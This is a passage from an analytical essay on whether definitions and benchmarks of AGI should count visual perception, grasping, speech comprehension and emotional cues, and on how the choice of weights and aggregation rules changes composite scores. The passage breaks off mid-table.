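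GPT-6 Astra's results seem to support his view. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles. Few people could solve any of the mathematics problems. Yet Astra scored 27.5 per cent on a set of counting questions, all of which three ordinary people could answer.

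This contrast exaggerates the pattern, because Su and colleagues looked for questions that people could answer and models couldn't. With enough searching, one could probably find such questions in any field. BabyVision is less open to this objection because its designers started from what children can do.

High scores on difficult visual tests can also overstate how well a model sees. Chen and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on MMMU, which asks college-level questions about pictures and diagrams, almost twice its score on their test. But *MMGist* (2026) gave five models the MMMU questions without the pictures, and they still answered 51.2 per cent correctly. The wording of some questions gives the answer away, and others require only general knowledge. Knowledge rather than vision therefore explains part of the gap between models' performance on expert and childlike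 visual tasks.

Language is a bigger exception to Moravec's rule that what is easy for people is hard for machines. Following an ordinary conversation is easy for people and was very hard for computers for decades, but language models now do it well. The OECD's 2024 ratings also put vision above problem solving, although this is weak evidence because the scales are only loosely matched.

The supply of training data may explain the exceptions better than evolution does. The internet contains an enormous amount of text and many labelled pictures, but few recordings of how hard a hand squeezes a paper cup. If data are the main obstacle, robots could catch up once companies collect enough recordings, and their slow progress wouldn't show that grasping requires a different kind of intelligence. Of the four abilities, grasping still fits Moravec's observation best. Many six-year-olds can set a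 table, a task the OECD judged too hard for the best robots of 2024 to do reliably.

Moravec's observation is about how well machines do compared with people, so it could be true even if seeing and grasping loaded strongly on the same factor as mathematics. In Su and colleagues' results, the eight models' scores on counting correlate at about 0.93 with their scores on recognising objects, actions, colours and the like. Models that count badly by human standards still differ in how badly they count, and the better ones tend to be better at recognition too. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99.

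### Do visual and spatial tests share the general factor?

The best evidence comes from *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, by Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026). In August 2026 they analysed 51 models on 12 benchmarks that developers use for robotics and spatial reasoning. In one benchmark, a model has to point to free space where an object could go, and in another it has to work out the layout of a scene from several views.

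The benchmarks of seeing and spatial reasoning all correlated positively with one another, forming a positive manifold. The average correlation was 0.49, which is similar to the average for human mental tests but lower than the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found for language models on written tests. The first principal component explained 55 per cent of the variance, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor explained 75 per cent in mostly written benchmarks.

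Navasardyan and Davtyan then compared the models' scores on this component with their results on nine benchmarks not designed to test spatial ability. Among the 32 models with enough results, the two rankings correlated at 0.95, which suggests that general ability largely determines a model's overall performance on the 12 tests.

The general component explains much less of the variance in some individual tests than in the total score. The tests' loadings on it ranged from 0.48 for questions about everyday photographs to 0.88 for judging depth, position and number in pictures, which means it explains 23 and 77 per cent of the variance in those two tests. As with the tests of object recognition, the total can track general ability closely even though some of its parts mostly measure something else.

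Six of the nine general benchmarks also involved images or video, so the 0.95 correlation is partly between tests that both involve vision. The correlations with purely written tests were lower, at 0.87 for a test of academic knowledge (16 models) and 0.73 for a set of graduate-level science questions (23 models). Both are high, but the second is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.92.

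To find out what the spatial tests had in common besides general ability, Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the part of each score that the nine general benchmarks predicted. The average correlation between the tests, ignoring sign, fell from 0.49 to 0.25. With 51 models, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11, so the tests still had something else in common, but not very much.

Some narrower abilities remained almost as distinct after controlling for general ability. Two tests of pointing still correlated at 0.80, down from 0.86. With the same control, models that were better at judging space in videos were somewhat worse at comparing several pictures (−0.36). Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general ability from separate tests, which Krakauer did not, so their negative correlation is better evidence of a real trade-off.

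*DatBench* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker general factor in 27 smaller models, which had 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. Answering general questions about pictures correlated at 0.90 with understanding charts and at 0.76 with mathematics. But locating an object from a description correlated at −0.29 with understanding documents, and mathematics correlated at −0.19 with spatial reasoning.

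Neither negative correlation is reliably different from zero with so few models. The true correlation between locating objects and understanding documents could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1. But a strong general factor across all kinds of seeing would have produced a clearly positive correlation.

The difference in results may come from the range of models tested. Those in Navasardyan and Davtyan's study had between 1 billion and at least 241 billion parameters and came out between 2024 and 2026. As with written tests, a wider range of models raises correlations. Joshi and colleagues also removed many questions that models could answer without the picture. Such questions can strengthen a visual test's correlation with written tests because they make it partly a test of language.

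A weakness that all models share may not show up in correlations between their scores. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including several involving objects and space and several involving other people. Performance varied more across capabilities than across model families. AI systems can therefore have a strong general factor even if their profile of abilities looks nothing like a human's.

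None of these studies measured grasping. The 12 benchmarks include questions about what a robot could pick up, but none involves a robot picking anything up, and ten of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Prunty and colleagues leave out psychomotor abilities because they don't apply to AI. That reason holds for chatbots, but robot arms do need psychomotor abilities. The general factor in AI thus extends to many visual and spatial questions, but these studies did not measure its link with using a hand, hearing speech in noise or reading a face.

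### Does training one ability improve another?

Training experiments can reveal more than correlations because researchers change one thing and see what else changes. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes one that tested whether gains in language carry over to vision. The researchers further trained a version of Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts images, on written reasoning alone. The model improved on picture questions that required a lot of reasoning, but little or not at all on questions about factual knowledge.

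The likely explanation is that many visual questions require a model to work out what is in the picture and then reason about it. Better reasoning helps with the second step, so a model could score higher on visual tests without any improvement in visual perception. This might also explain part of the correlation between written and visual benchmarks.

*More Than Seeing* (2026) tested the opposite direction, from vision to language. Researchers trained matched models with and without the image content in their training data, then tested them on 15 written benchmarks. The averages were nearly equal at every model size, although the models trained with images did better in programming, general understanding and common-sense reasoning.

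So learning to see did little for language in general. This doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because the models may already have learned from text whatever they could have learned from images. A child who has read hundreds of books gains little vocabulary from one more, even though reading does build vocabulary. Transfer should be easier to detect when researchers have plenty of data for one ability and very little for the other, as with language and grasping.

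Training can also improve one ability at the expense of another. Joshi and colleagues compared small models that reason at length before answering with versions that answer directly. The reasoning versions scored about 37 per cent higher than the others in mathematics but about 54 per cent lower at reading text in photographs. They tended to get stuck in long, unproductive chains of reasoning about things they couldn't make out. This may be a fault in how small models use their reasoning rather than a conflict between reasoning and seeing, but in either case training that improves reasoning doesn't automatically improve perception.

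Specialised training also matters for spatial tasks. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's ranking on four selected benchmarks, a small Tencent model designed for robotics came sixth out of 51, ahead of many much larger general models. If only general ability mattered, a model that small would have ranked far lower.

### One network or one ability?

Many current models accept text, pictures and sound, and some robotics companies train vision-language-action models, in which one network turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Even if one network can see, understand speech and grasp, these need not be one ability. The network may have learned something that all these tasks draw on, or it may store many unrelated skills, as one phone can hold a map app and a piano-teaching app.

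An AI system could perform well on all these tasks with either one general ability or several separate ones, so good performance can't settle the question. A better test is to compare one network trained on several tasks with separate networks trained on one task each, using the same data for each task. If the shared network learns to grasp from fewer examples, something it learned from the other tasks must have helped.

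Suppose that a robot hand needs 1,000 demonstrations to learn to lift unfamiliar cups when its network starts untrained, 400 when the network has already learned language, and 450 when it has been trained on the same text with the words scrambled. Understanding language then accounts for only 50 of the 600 demonstrations saved, and the rest of the saving comes from having been trained on something. Without the scrambled-text comparison, the whole saving would look like transfer from language to grasping.

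Transfer between two capacities wouldn't show that all four belong together. Seeing and grasping both require information about shape, so practice at one might help the other even if neither had anything to do with emotion. Gains would be evidence for one common ability if they spread to all four, including between unlikely pairs such as reading faces and gripping cups, and persisted under controls like the scrambled text. If gains appeared only between tasks with similar content, and separate networks otherwise did just as well, the single network would be little more than a collection of different skills.

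Researchers can also disable chosen parts of a network, far more precisely than any injury damages a brain. If disabling a few parts made the system worse at all four capacities, those capacities would probably share a mechanism. If disabling one set of parts affected only grasping and disabling another affected only speech, the case for separate abilities would be stronger. The test would have to exclude the parts that read the input, because disabling them would harm every task without showing that the tasks share an ability, much as blindness stops people from completing written puzzles even when their reasoning is intact.

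Training results so far show partial transfer between language and vision. Written reasoning helps with some picture questions but not others, and images help with some written tests but barely change the average. Thomson's sampling theory predicts this pattern. But the experiments cover only these two areas, which have the most training data. An experiment that added movement, sound and faces would be a much stronger test of whether one ability underlies all four capacities.

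## Which of the four capacities do definitions of AGI count?

There isn't yet enough evidence to decide which of the four capacities a definition of AGI should include, partly because researchers haven't checked whether the general factor in AI test scores extends to robotic grasping or reading emotions in faces. People who define AGI still have to choose, and to decide how to combine the capacities they include.

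### Ten domains worth 10 points each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they took ten domains from the CHC model, chose tasks for each, and made each domain worth 10 per cent of the total score. A system counts as AGI when it scores 100 per cent. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models.

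| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these totals are weak evidence of what the best AI of late 2026 can do. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

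Seeing and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, which got zero in both domains because it couldn't process images or sound. They also affect other domains, such as working memory, where 8 of the 10 points are for remembering and manipulating images, sounds or both.

A model can score zero and still have some ability. Visual reasoning is worth 2 points, and a model gets them only if it can do a range of tasks, including scoring above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks. GPT-5 got 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning, although Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that it scored 70.8 per cent on part of one of these benchmarks, where people average 88.9 per cent.

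For speech, Hendrycks and colleagues mainly test whether a system can write down what it hears. Speech recognition is worth 4 points, and GPT-5 got them all. For full marks, a model has to get fewer words wrong than human listeners, whose error rates are 5.83 per cent in clear recordings and 12.69 per cent in more difficult ones. A system could do this without understanding what the speaker meant, as people could in the hearing tests where they repeat sentences. The reading comprehension tests require understanding, but they use written text. A transcript also leaves out the tone of voice, from which a listener might learn that the person asking for a cup is upset.

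Emotional cues have no domain of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score covers interpersonal skills in three places:

- General knowledge includes knowing how people usually feel, such as whether cruelty to children would make them angry.
- Visual processing includes writing captions for pictures, which requires recognising emotions in faces.
- On-the-spot reasoning includes theory of mind. In a sample question, Mary carries a can of crisps to the till, and the system has to say whether she knows that the crisps are mouldy.

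A system can answer the first and third kinds of question from text alone. The second kind has little effect on the total score. Captioning is one of five perception tasks, and a system gets 2 points for doing one of them and 4 for doing them all. A system that couldn't read faces would therefore lose 2 points. It might lose one more for failing to pick out the angriest voice, an example given for one of the speed tests, but it could still score about 97 per cent. The list has no separate item for responding well to someone who is upset.

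Hendrycks and colleagues don't count grasping at all. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure "capabilities of the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest task is worth 1 point and involves moving a virtual mouse, for instance to close browser tabs quickly. In another task, the system sees a picture of a suitcase and chooses the path the zip should follow, so it can get credit for knowing how to close a suitcase even if it can't physically close one.

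Recent versions of the CHC model include psychomotor ability, so the model doesn't require this choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing the domains in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop one after a system does badly in it. But it distinguishes the origin of CHC theory from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI. Choosing which CHC abilities to carry over was another such decision.

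Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also recommend reporting the ten separate scores, because a system with a total of 90 per cent could have no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates their totals under different rules. The weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, since that requires full marks in everything, but they do affect whether it reaches a lower threshold. A model could score above 95 per cent without being able to read emotion in a face or a voice. Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring that high by the end of 2028.

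### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

All four capacities appear in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the basic ones together.

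This definition puts both visual perception and speech comprehension under perception. Unlike the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it lists understanding the meaning of spoken language as a separate ability from telling sounds apart.

Grasping comes under generation, which includes the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators". Generation covers only how well a system carries out an action, such as closing its fingers around a cup without dropping it. Deciding which cup to pick up would belong to reasoning or planning. Burnell and colleagues don't describe touch in detail because they think its importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear, although they expect it to be useful in cooking and manufacturing. Someone testing a robot's grip on a paper cup would probably have to add touch.

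Social cognition includes interpreting facial expressions, tone of voice and body language, reasoning about what other people feel, and responding appropriately. This is close to the fourth capacity in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, reading emotional cues.

Burnell and colleagues propose a way of testing AI but give no results for real systems. They would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions. For each of ten faculties, they would calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms. They would report the ten percentages as a profile, without combining them into a total.

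Each of the ten faculties still combines several tasks. Suppose generation consists of writing, speaking, using a computer and moving, weighted equally. A system that scores 95, 95, 90 and 0 averages 70, while a typical adult who scores 65, 75, 60 and 72 averages 68. The system would score higher in generation even though it can't move. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tasks within a faculty, but suggest that statistical models may work better than simple averages.

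They also predict that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They reason that each faculty matters for different tasks. For example, a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and one that understands people poorly will struggle in complicated social situations. The prediction is plausible, but failing at a few kinds of task would be enough to make it true. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test how each faculty affects performance in practice.

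The prediction also depends on what counts as a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues apply the term to a system that scores below the human median in even one faculty. Most people would fail that test. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the chance of being above the median in all n of them is

1 ÷ (n + 1).

For ten faculties that is 1 in 11 adults, or about 9 per cent. The rest would each have at least one "significant" weakness. A below-median score therefore can't show that a system is less general than people, though the complete lack of an ability that nearly everyone has would be much better evidence.

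Whether a system has an ability can depend on what it is connected to. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so the same model might fail at motor control as a chatbot but pass when it controls a robot arm. The software around a model can also make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It scored 62.7 per cent with the test organisers' standard software, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

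### Non-physical tasks and paid work

Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI paper, from 2023, excludes grasping. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes its requirement that AGI be able to do "a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones", which could include seeing, following speech and reading emotions. A system is "competent AGI" when it does as well as the median skilled adult and "expert AGI" when it reaches the 90th percentile. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the 2026 framework, which includes motor control.

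OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wu (2026), in the Chinese-language article *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, points out that this definition requires neither consciousness nor emotion. A system might still need to read people's emotions, because nurses and teachers do so as part of their jobs. Similarly, grasping matters to the extent that people are paid to use their hands.

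Whether a system without hands could meet this definition depends on how "most" is measured. For example, an economy might have 60 people doing manual work for £30,000 a year each and 40 doing desk work for £50,000. An AI system that outperformed people at all the desk work and none of the manual work would cover 40 per cent of the jobs but 53 per cent of the pay, so it would count as AGI only if "most" referred to pay.

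OpenAI now uses the term more loosely. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, so nobody can tell which capacities they meant.

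Some definitions require a body. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a website that tracks progress, compares AI with an average human and requires it to be able to act on the physical world.

The table below compares these definitions, together with the one that Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks use in *Nature*.

| Definition | Visual perception | Grasping | Speech comprehension | Emotional cues | How the parts combine |
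|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, as a domain worth 10 points | No | Partly, mainly as transcription | Indirectly, for a few points | Added up, with AGI at 100 per cent |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, under perception | Yes, as motor control | Yes, under perception | Yes, under social cognition | Ten separate results and no total |
| Levels of AGI | If among the non-physical tasks | No | If among the non-physical tasks | If among the non-physical tasks | Percentile among skilled adults, over a wide range of tasks |
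| OpenAI's charter | Where work requires it | Where work requires it | Where work requires it | Where work requires it | Better than humans at most valuable work |
| *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* | Implied | Yes, as physical action | Implied | Implied | Comparison with an average human |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | As a cognitive task | No | As a cognitive task | As a cognitive task | "Almost all" human cognitive tasks |

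Grasping is the capacity on which these definitions disagree most clearly.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) argues that current language models have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the paper's evidence as a series of levels. The first is adequate conversation, and the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached both. A system could in principle demonstrate all these abilities through text.

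Chen and colleagues answer the objection that such models have no bodies with examples, which a reader quotes on Daily Nous. People would regard an alien that had no body and communicated only by radio as intelligent, and likewise a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move, yet nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Chen and colleagues conclude that people who demand a body only from AI show an anthropocentric bias, and that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

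The philosopher Daniel Story objects in a comment that their own definition is anthropocentric. It starts from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien lacks an ability that humans have, so it may be highly intelligent without having general intelligence by their definition.

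Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control isn't cognitive, but psychologists disagree about that. They could also say that "almost all" allows exceptions, but then they would need to explain why movement should be one and, say, long-term memory should not.

Another commenter, Will Conner, makes the related point that we may agree that the alien and the brain in a vat are both intelligent, but *general* intelligence may require more. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

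Conner also thinks the charge of bias is misplaced. People who say that intelligence requires a body don't usually mean a human body, and many of them consider some molluscs intelligent. They argue that a generally intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. This is a better argument for embodiment, but it doesn't establish that a system needs hands, because a program that writes code, runs it and corrects the errors is also responding to feedback.

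*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes this middle position. It argues that an intelligent agent needs motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. None of these requires a body, but the agent's symbols must be connected to things in its environment. For instance, an agent can't prefer one state of the world to another if its symbols for those states refer to nothing.

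Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, treat the body as more important. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* uses the example of passing the salt, for which a person relies on a sense of where their hand is, memories of what a salt shaker feels like, and an awareness of who asked and why. The example describes well how several of the four capacities work together in people, but it doesn't show that a machine would have to do the task the same way.

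Hawking's case supports a narrower conclusion than Chen and colleagues draw from it. He had normal use of his hands until his early twenties, so his life shows that someone can keep a powerful intellect after losing most movement, but it leaves open whether a mind could develop without ever having had a body. That may not matter to Chen and colleagues, who judge a system by what it can do now.

The more serious problem is inferring that a capacity isn't part of intelligence because it is separable from reasoning. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason well, so language is separable from reasoning too, but few people would conclude that a definition of AGI should leave out language.

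### Would the same reasons exclude sight and hearing?

The alien on the radio doesn't need to see or hear any more than it needs to grasp. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and later took a university degree and wrote several books. If Hawking's case shows that general intelligence doesn't require skilled hands, Keller's shows equally well that it doesn't require sight or hearing.

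But each of these people lacked some capacities and had others. Keller, for example, learned language through words that her teacher spelled into her hand. The examples show that no single capacity is essential, but not whether a system could do without all of them. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues think that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but that each additional one probably helps.

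Hendrycks and colleagues count sight and hearing in their test, but not the use of the hands. A blind professor couldn't score above 90 per cent, because visual processing is worth 10 points, while a professor who couldn't move their hands would lose no points for being unable to grasp. They could reasonably reply that the test describes the usual range of adult abilities and doesn't imply that everyone who lacks one is unintelligent, but that range also includes using one's hands.

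They say they left out motor skills because they want to test minds rather than sensors and actuators. Yet they test vision without testing cameras, by giving every system the same image files. Researchers could do the same for grasping by giving every system the same robot hand, real or simulated. If a person controlling the hand remotely lifted 90 out of 100 unfamiliar cups and an AI system lifted 55, the quality of the hand couldn't explain the difference. The person would need time to practise, and both would need the same information from cameras and touch sensors.

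Chatbots' lack of hands can't justify excluding grasping either. GPT-4 couldn't process sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for auditory processing instead of leaving the domain out. They also award 3 points for generating images and short videos, although they acknowledge that people often need tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture.

The correlations in people don't justify leaving out grasping either. The evidence on manual skill is poor, but it suggests that reasoning is about as closely related to manual skill as to hearing speech in noise or reading emotions. Anyone who excludes grasping for being too weakly related to reasoning would have trouble defending the 2 points for transcribing noisy recordings.

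A better reason for leaving out grasping is that it doesn't matter for every purpose. Someone assessing whether AI could break into computer networks can ignore grasping, and probably the reading of faces too, but someone planning a care home needs to consider both. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this to some extent by having a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They include physical work in that category but not in their test of AGI, so a system could score 100 per cent on the test and still be unable to help a resident get dressed.

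## How much does the choice of weights change the result?

Disagreements about how much grasping should count matter in practice only if they change which system scores highest. Whether they do depends on how uneven each system's abilities are and how closely those abilities correlate.

### Two systems that change places

Suppose that two AI systems take tests of the four capacities, each with a maximum of 100 points.

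| System | Visual perception | Grasping | Speech comprehension | Emotional cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 20 | 95 | 80 |
| Q | 70 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

With equal weights, Q is slightly ahead of P, averaging 72.5 to P's 71.25. If grasping counts for 10 per cent and the other three abilities for 30 per cent each, P leads by 81.5 to 72. P is better at three of the abilities and Q is much better at grasping, so neither system dominates the other.

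The weight on grasping largely determines whether P or Q wins. P leads by 10 to 20 points on the other abilities, and Q leads by 55 in grasping. P therefore wins if grasping gets less than about 15 per cent of the weight (10 ÷ 65), and Q wins if it gets more than about 27 per cent (20 ÷ 75). Between those two figures, the winner depends on how people divide the remaining weight among the other abilities.

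If every possible split of the weights is equally likely, P wins about 54 per cent of the time. This is the kind of case Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind when they say that an equally plausible Model Y will always disagree with Model X. But the disagreement depends on P's low grasping score. If P had scored 65 for grasping instead of 20, it would win under about 94 per cent of weightings, although Q would still be better at grasping.

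Changing a test's units has the same effect as changing its weight. If the testers scored grasping out of 50, P's 20 would become 10 and Q's 75 would become 37.5. A simple average of the four scores would then put P ahead, 68.75 to 63.1, even though nobody had explicitly changed the weights.

Psychologists usually standardise the scores, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of a reference group. The choice of reference group then determines the weights. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in grasping and 5 in speech, one point in speech counts as much as four in grasping. If the reference group were surgeons, the standard deviation in grasping might also be only 5 points, and a point would then count the same in both.

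Even with standardised scores, it can be unclear how much each ability contributes to the differences between people's totals. Suppose two abilities each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Each ability supplies one unit, and the third comes from their overlap, so it belongs to neither alone. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (2014) explains the problem geometrically and shows that a component's unique contribution is unambiguous only when the components are uncorrelated. Giving ten domains 10 points each therefore fixes the maximum score in each domain, but not how much each domain affects the ranking.

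### Why correlation makes weights less important

Two people who choose different weights will still rank a population similarly if the abilities correlate strongly. Let a and b be their lists of weights, and let R be the table of correlations between the abilities. With standardised scores, the correlation between the two composites is

a′Rb ÷ √(a′Ra × b′Rb).

To get a′Rb, we multiply each weight in a by each weight in b and by the correlation between the two abilities, then add up the results. An ability's correlation with itself is 1.

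Suppose one person weights vision at 0.7 and the other three abilities at 0.1 each, while another weights emotional cues at 0.7 and the rest at 0.1 each. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.2, a′Rb is 0.328 and both a′Ra and b′Rb are 0.616, so the two composites correlate at 0.328 ÷ 0.616, or about 0.53. The table shows how the composites' correlation changes with the correlation between the abilities. The last column assumes that scores follow bell curves.

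| Correlation between abilities | Correlation between composites | Pairs of individuals ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 0.45 | 0.73 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 13% |

The choice of weights matters a lot in the first two rows and much less in the last. The four capacities in people probably belong near the top of the table. If reasoning were all they had in common, most correlations between them would be between about 0.05 and 0.2. Written tests of language models belong much closer to the bottom. With the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, these two very different sets of weights would produce composites that correlate at 0.89. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weighting is therefore strong for the wide construct they discuss and fairly weak for a list of written benchmarks.

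Composites agree more closely when their weights are less extreme. The two weightings that made P and Q change places would give composites that correlate at about 0.94 across a population, even if the four abilities were uncorrelated and equally variable. They still reversed the order of P and Q because P's abilities are so uneven. A high correlation between composites suggests that the choice of weights matters little for typical members of a population, but AI systems can be more like P.

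### What Wilks and Wainer showed

The choice of weights often makes little difference. In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938), the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that with enough positively correlated variables, almost any two weighted totals rank people in nearly the same way. What the variables have in common adds up in every total, while what is peculiar to each one matters less as more variables are added.

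For example, suppose one scheme gives half of the tests three times the weight of the other half, and another scheme does the reverse. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.2, the two totals correlate at 0.78 with four tests and 0.96 with forty. If the tests are uncorrelated, the totals correlate at 0.60 regardless of the number of tests.

*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies this to choosing people from the top of a list, as employers do, and concludes that the order stays almost the same under different weights. That is too strong as a general rule, because even two composites that correlate at 0.92 rank about one in eight pairs of people in opposite orders.

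Adding more tests also doesn't make a composite of the four capacities robust to the choice of weights. For example, there might be ten tests of each capacity, with correlations of 0.6 between tests of the same capacity and 0.2 between tests of different ones. If one person puts 70 per cent of the weight on the vision tests and another puts it on the emotion tests, their totals correlate at only 0.63. Infinitely many tests would raise this to just 0.65. Wilks's result requires weights that vary from test to test, but people who disagree about AGI want to change the weight of whole groups of tests.

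*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) makes a similar argument about predicting an outcome, such as job performance, from several test scores. Suppose the best weight for each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and a researcher uses 0.5 for all of them. Wainer calculated that with k uncorrelated scores, this would reduce the share of the outcome's variance that the scores explain by less than k/96 on average. With four scores, that limit is about 4 percentage points.

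Wainer's calculation contained an error. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, reports that later critics found the loss to be twice as large and the theorem less general than Wainer had claimed. Wainer hardly changed his mind. But a loss of k/48 of the outcome's variance with k scores, or 8 per cent with four, can be serious when little of that variance can be predicted. Wainer's result also covers best weights between 0 and 0.5. With weights in that range, four uncorrelated scores would explain a third of the outcome's variance on average, and equal weights would lose a quarter of that.

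Wainer's other, better argument for equal weights is that weights estimated from data partly fit the noise in those data, so they do worse on new cases. Equal weights avoid this because they aren't estimated. The same problem affects Gignac and Szodorai's idea of taking the weights for AGI from the correlations between AI systems' scores. With only a few dozen systems, many of them closely related, the estimated weights could easily be worse than equal ones.

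Connolly cites the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's advice to consider unequal weights only when there are fewer than ten measures. There are four capacities here, so by that rule unequal weights are worth considering.

People who use equal weights successfully also tend to know what they are trying to achieve. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, which defends equal weights for prediction, applies them to the choice of a bullet for the Denver police, who could say what they wanted from it. Researchers have no agreed outcome that a measure of general intelligence should predict, so they can't check how much predictive accuracy equal weights lose.

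Even when all sensible weightings agree, the total may measure the wrong thing. Connolly gives the example of two tests that correlate at 0.707. If the ability of interest is all they have in common, each test correlates with it at 0.84 and their average at about 0.91. But two intelligence tests might correlate because both require people to read instructions. In the worst case, neither test measures the intended ability, so no weighted total of the two does either. AI benchmarks could likewise correlate because they share a format, so agreement between weightings doesn't prove that the total measures general ability.

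### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

A weighted average assumes full compensation, meaning that a gain in one ability can always make up for a loss in another. With equal weights, P could lose 10 points in grasping, gain 10 in vision and have the same total. Other rules limit this. They belong to a family called generalised means, in which a number p controls how much compensation there is. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

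Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets closer to 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. The lower p is, the more the lowest score matters.

| Rule | p | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary average | 1 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 47.5 | 72.4 |
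| Lowest score | −∞ | 20 | 70 |

Q's result barely changes until the last row because its scores are so similar, but P's result falls steeply. Under the geometric mean, halving one score cancels out doubling another, so if P's grasping score fell from 20 to 10, its speech score would have to rise from 95 to 190 to compensate, which is impossible.

A stricter rule such as the geometric mean still requires a choice of weights. If grasping counts for 10 per cent and the other three abilities for 30 per cent each, P again scores higher, by about 76 to 72.

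In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential area, so an ordinary average gives too much credit to uneven systems. To show the effect, Fourati recalculated the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Rule | p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
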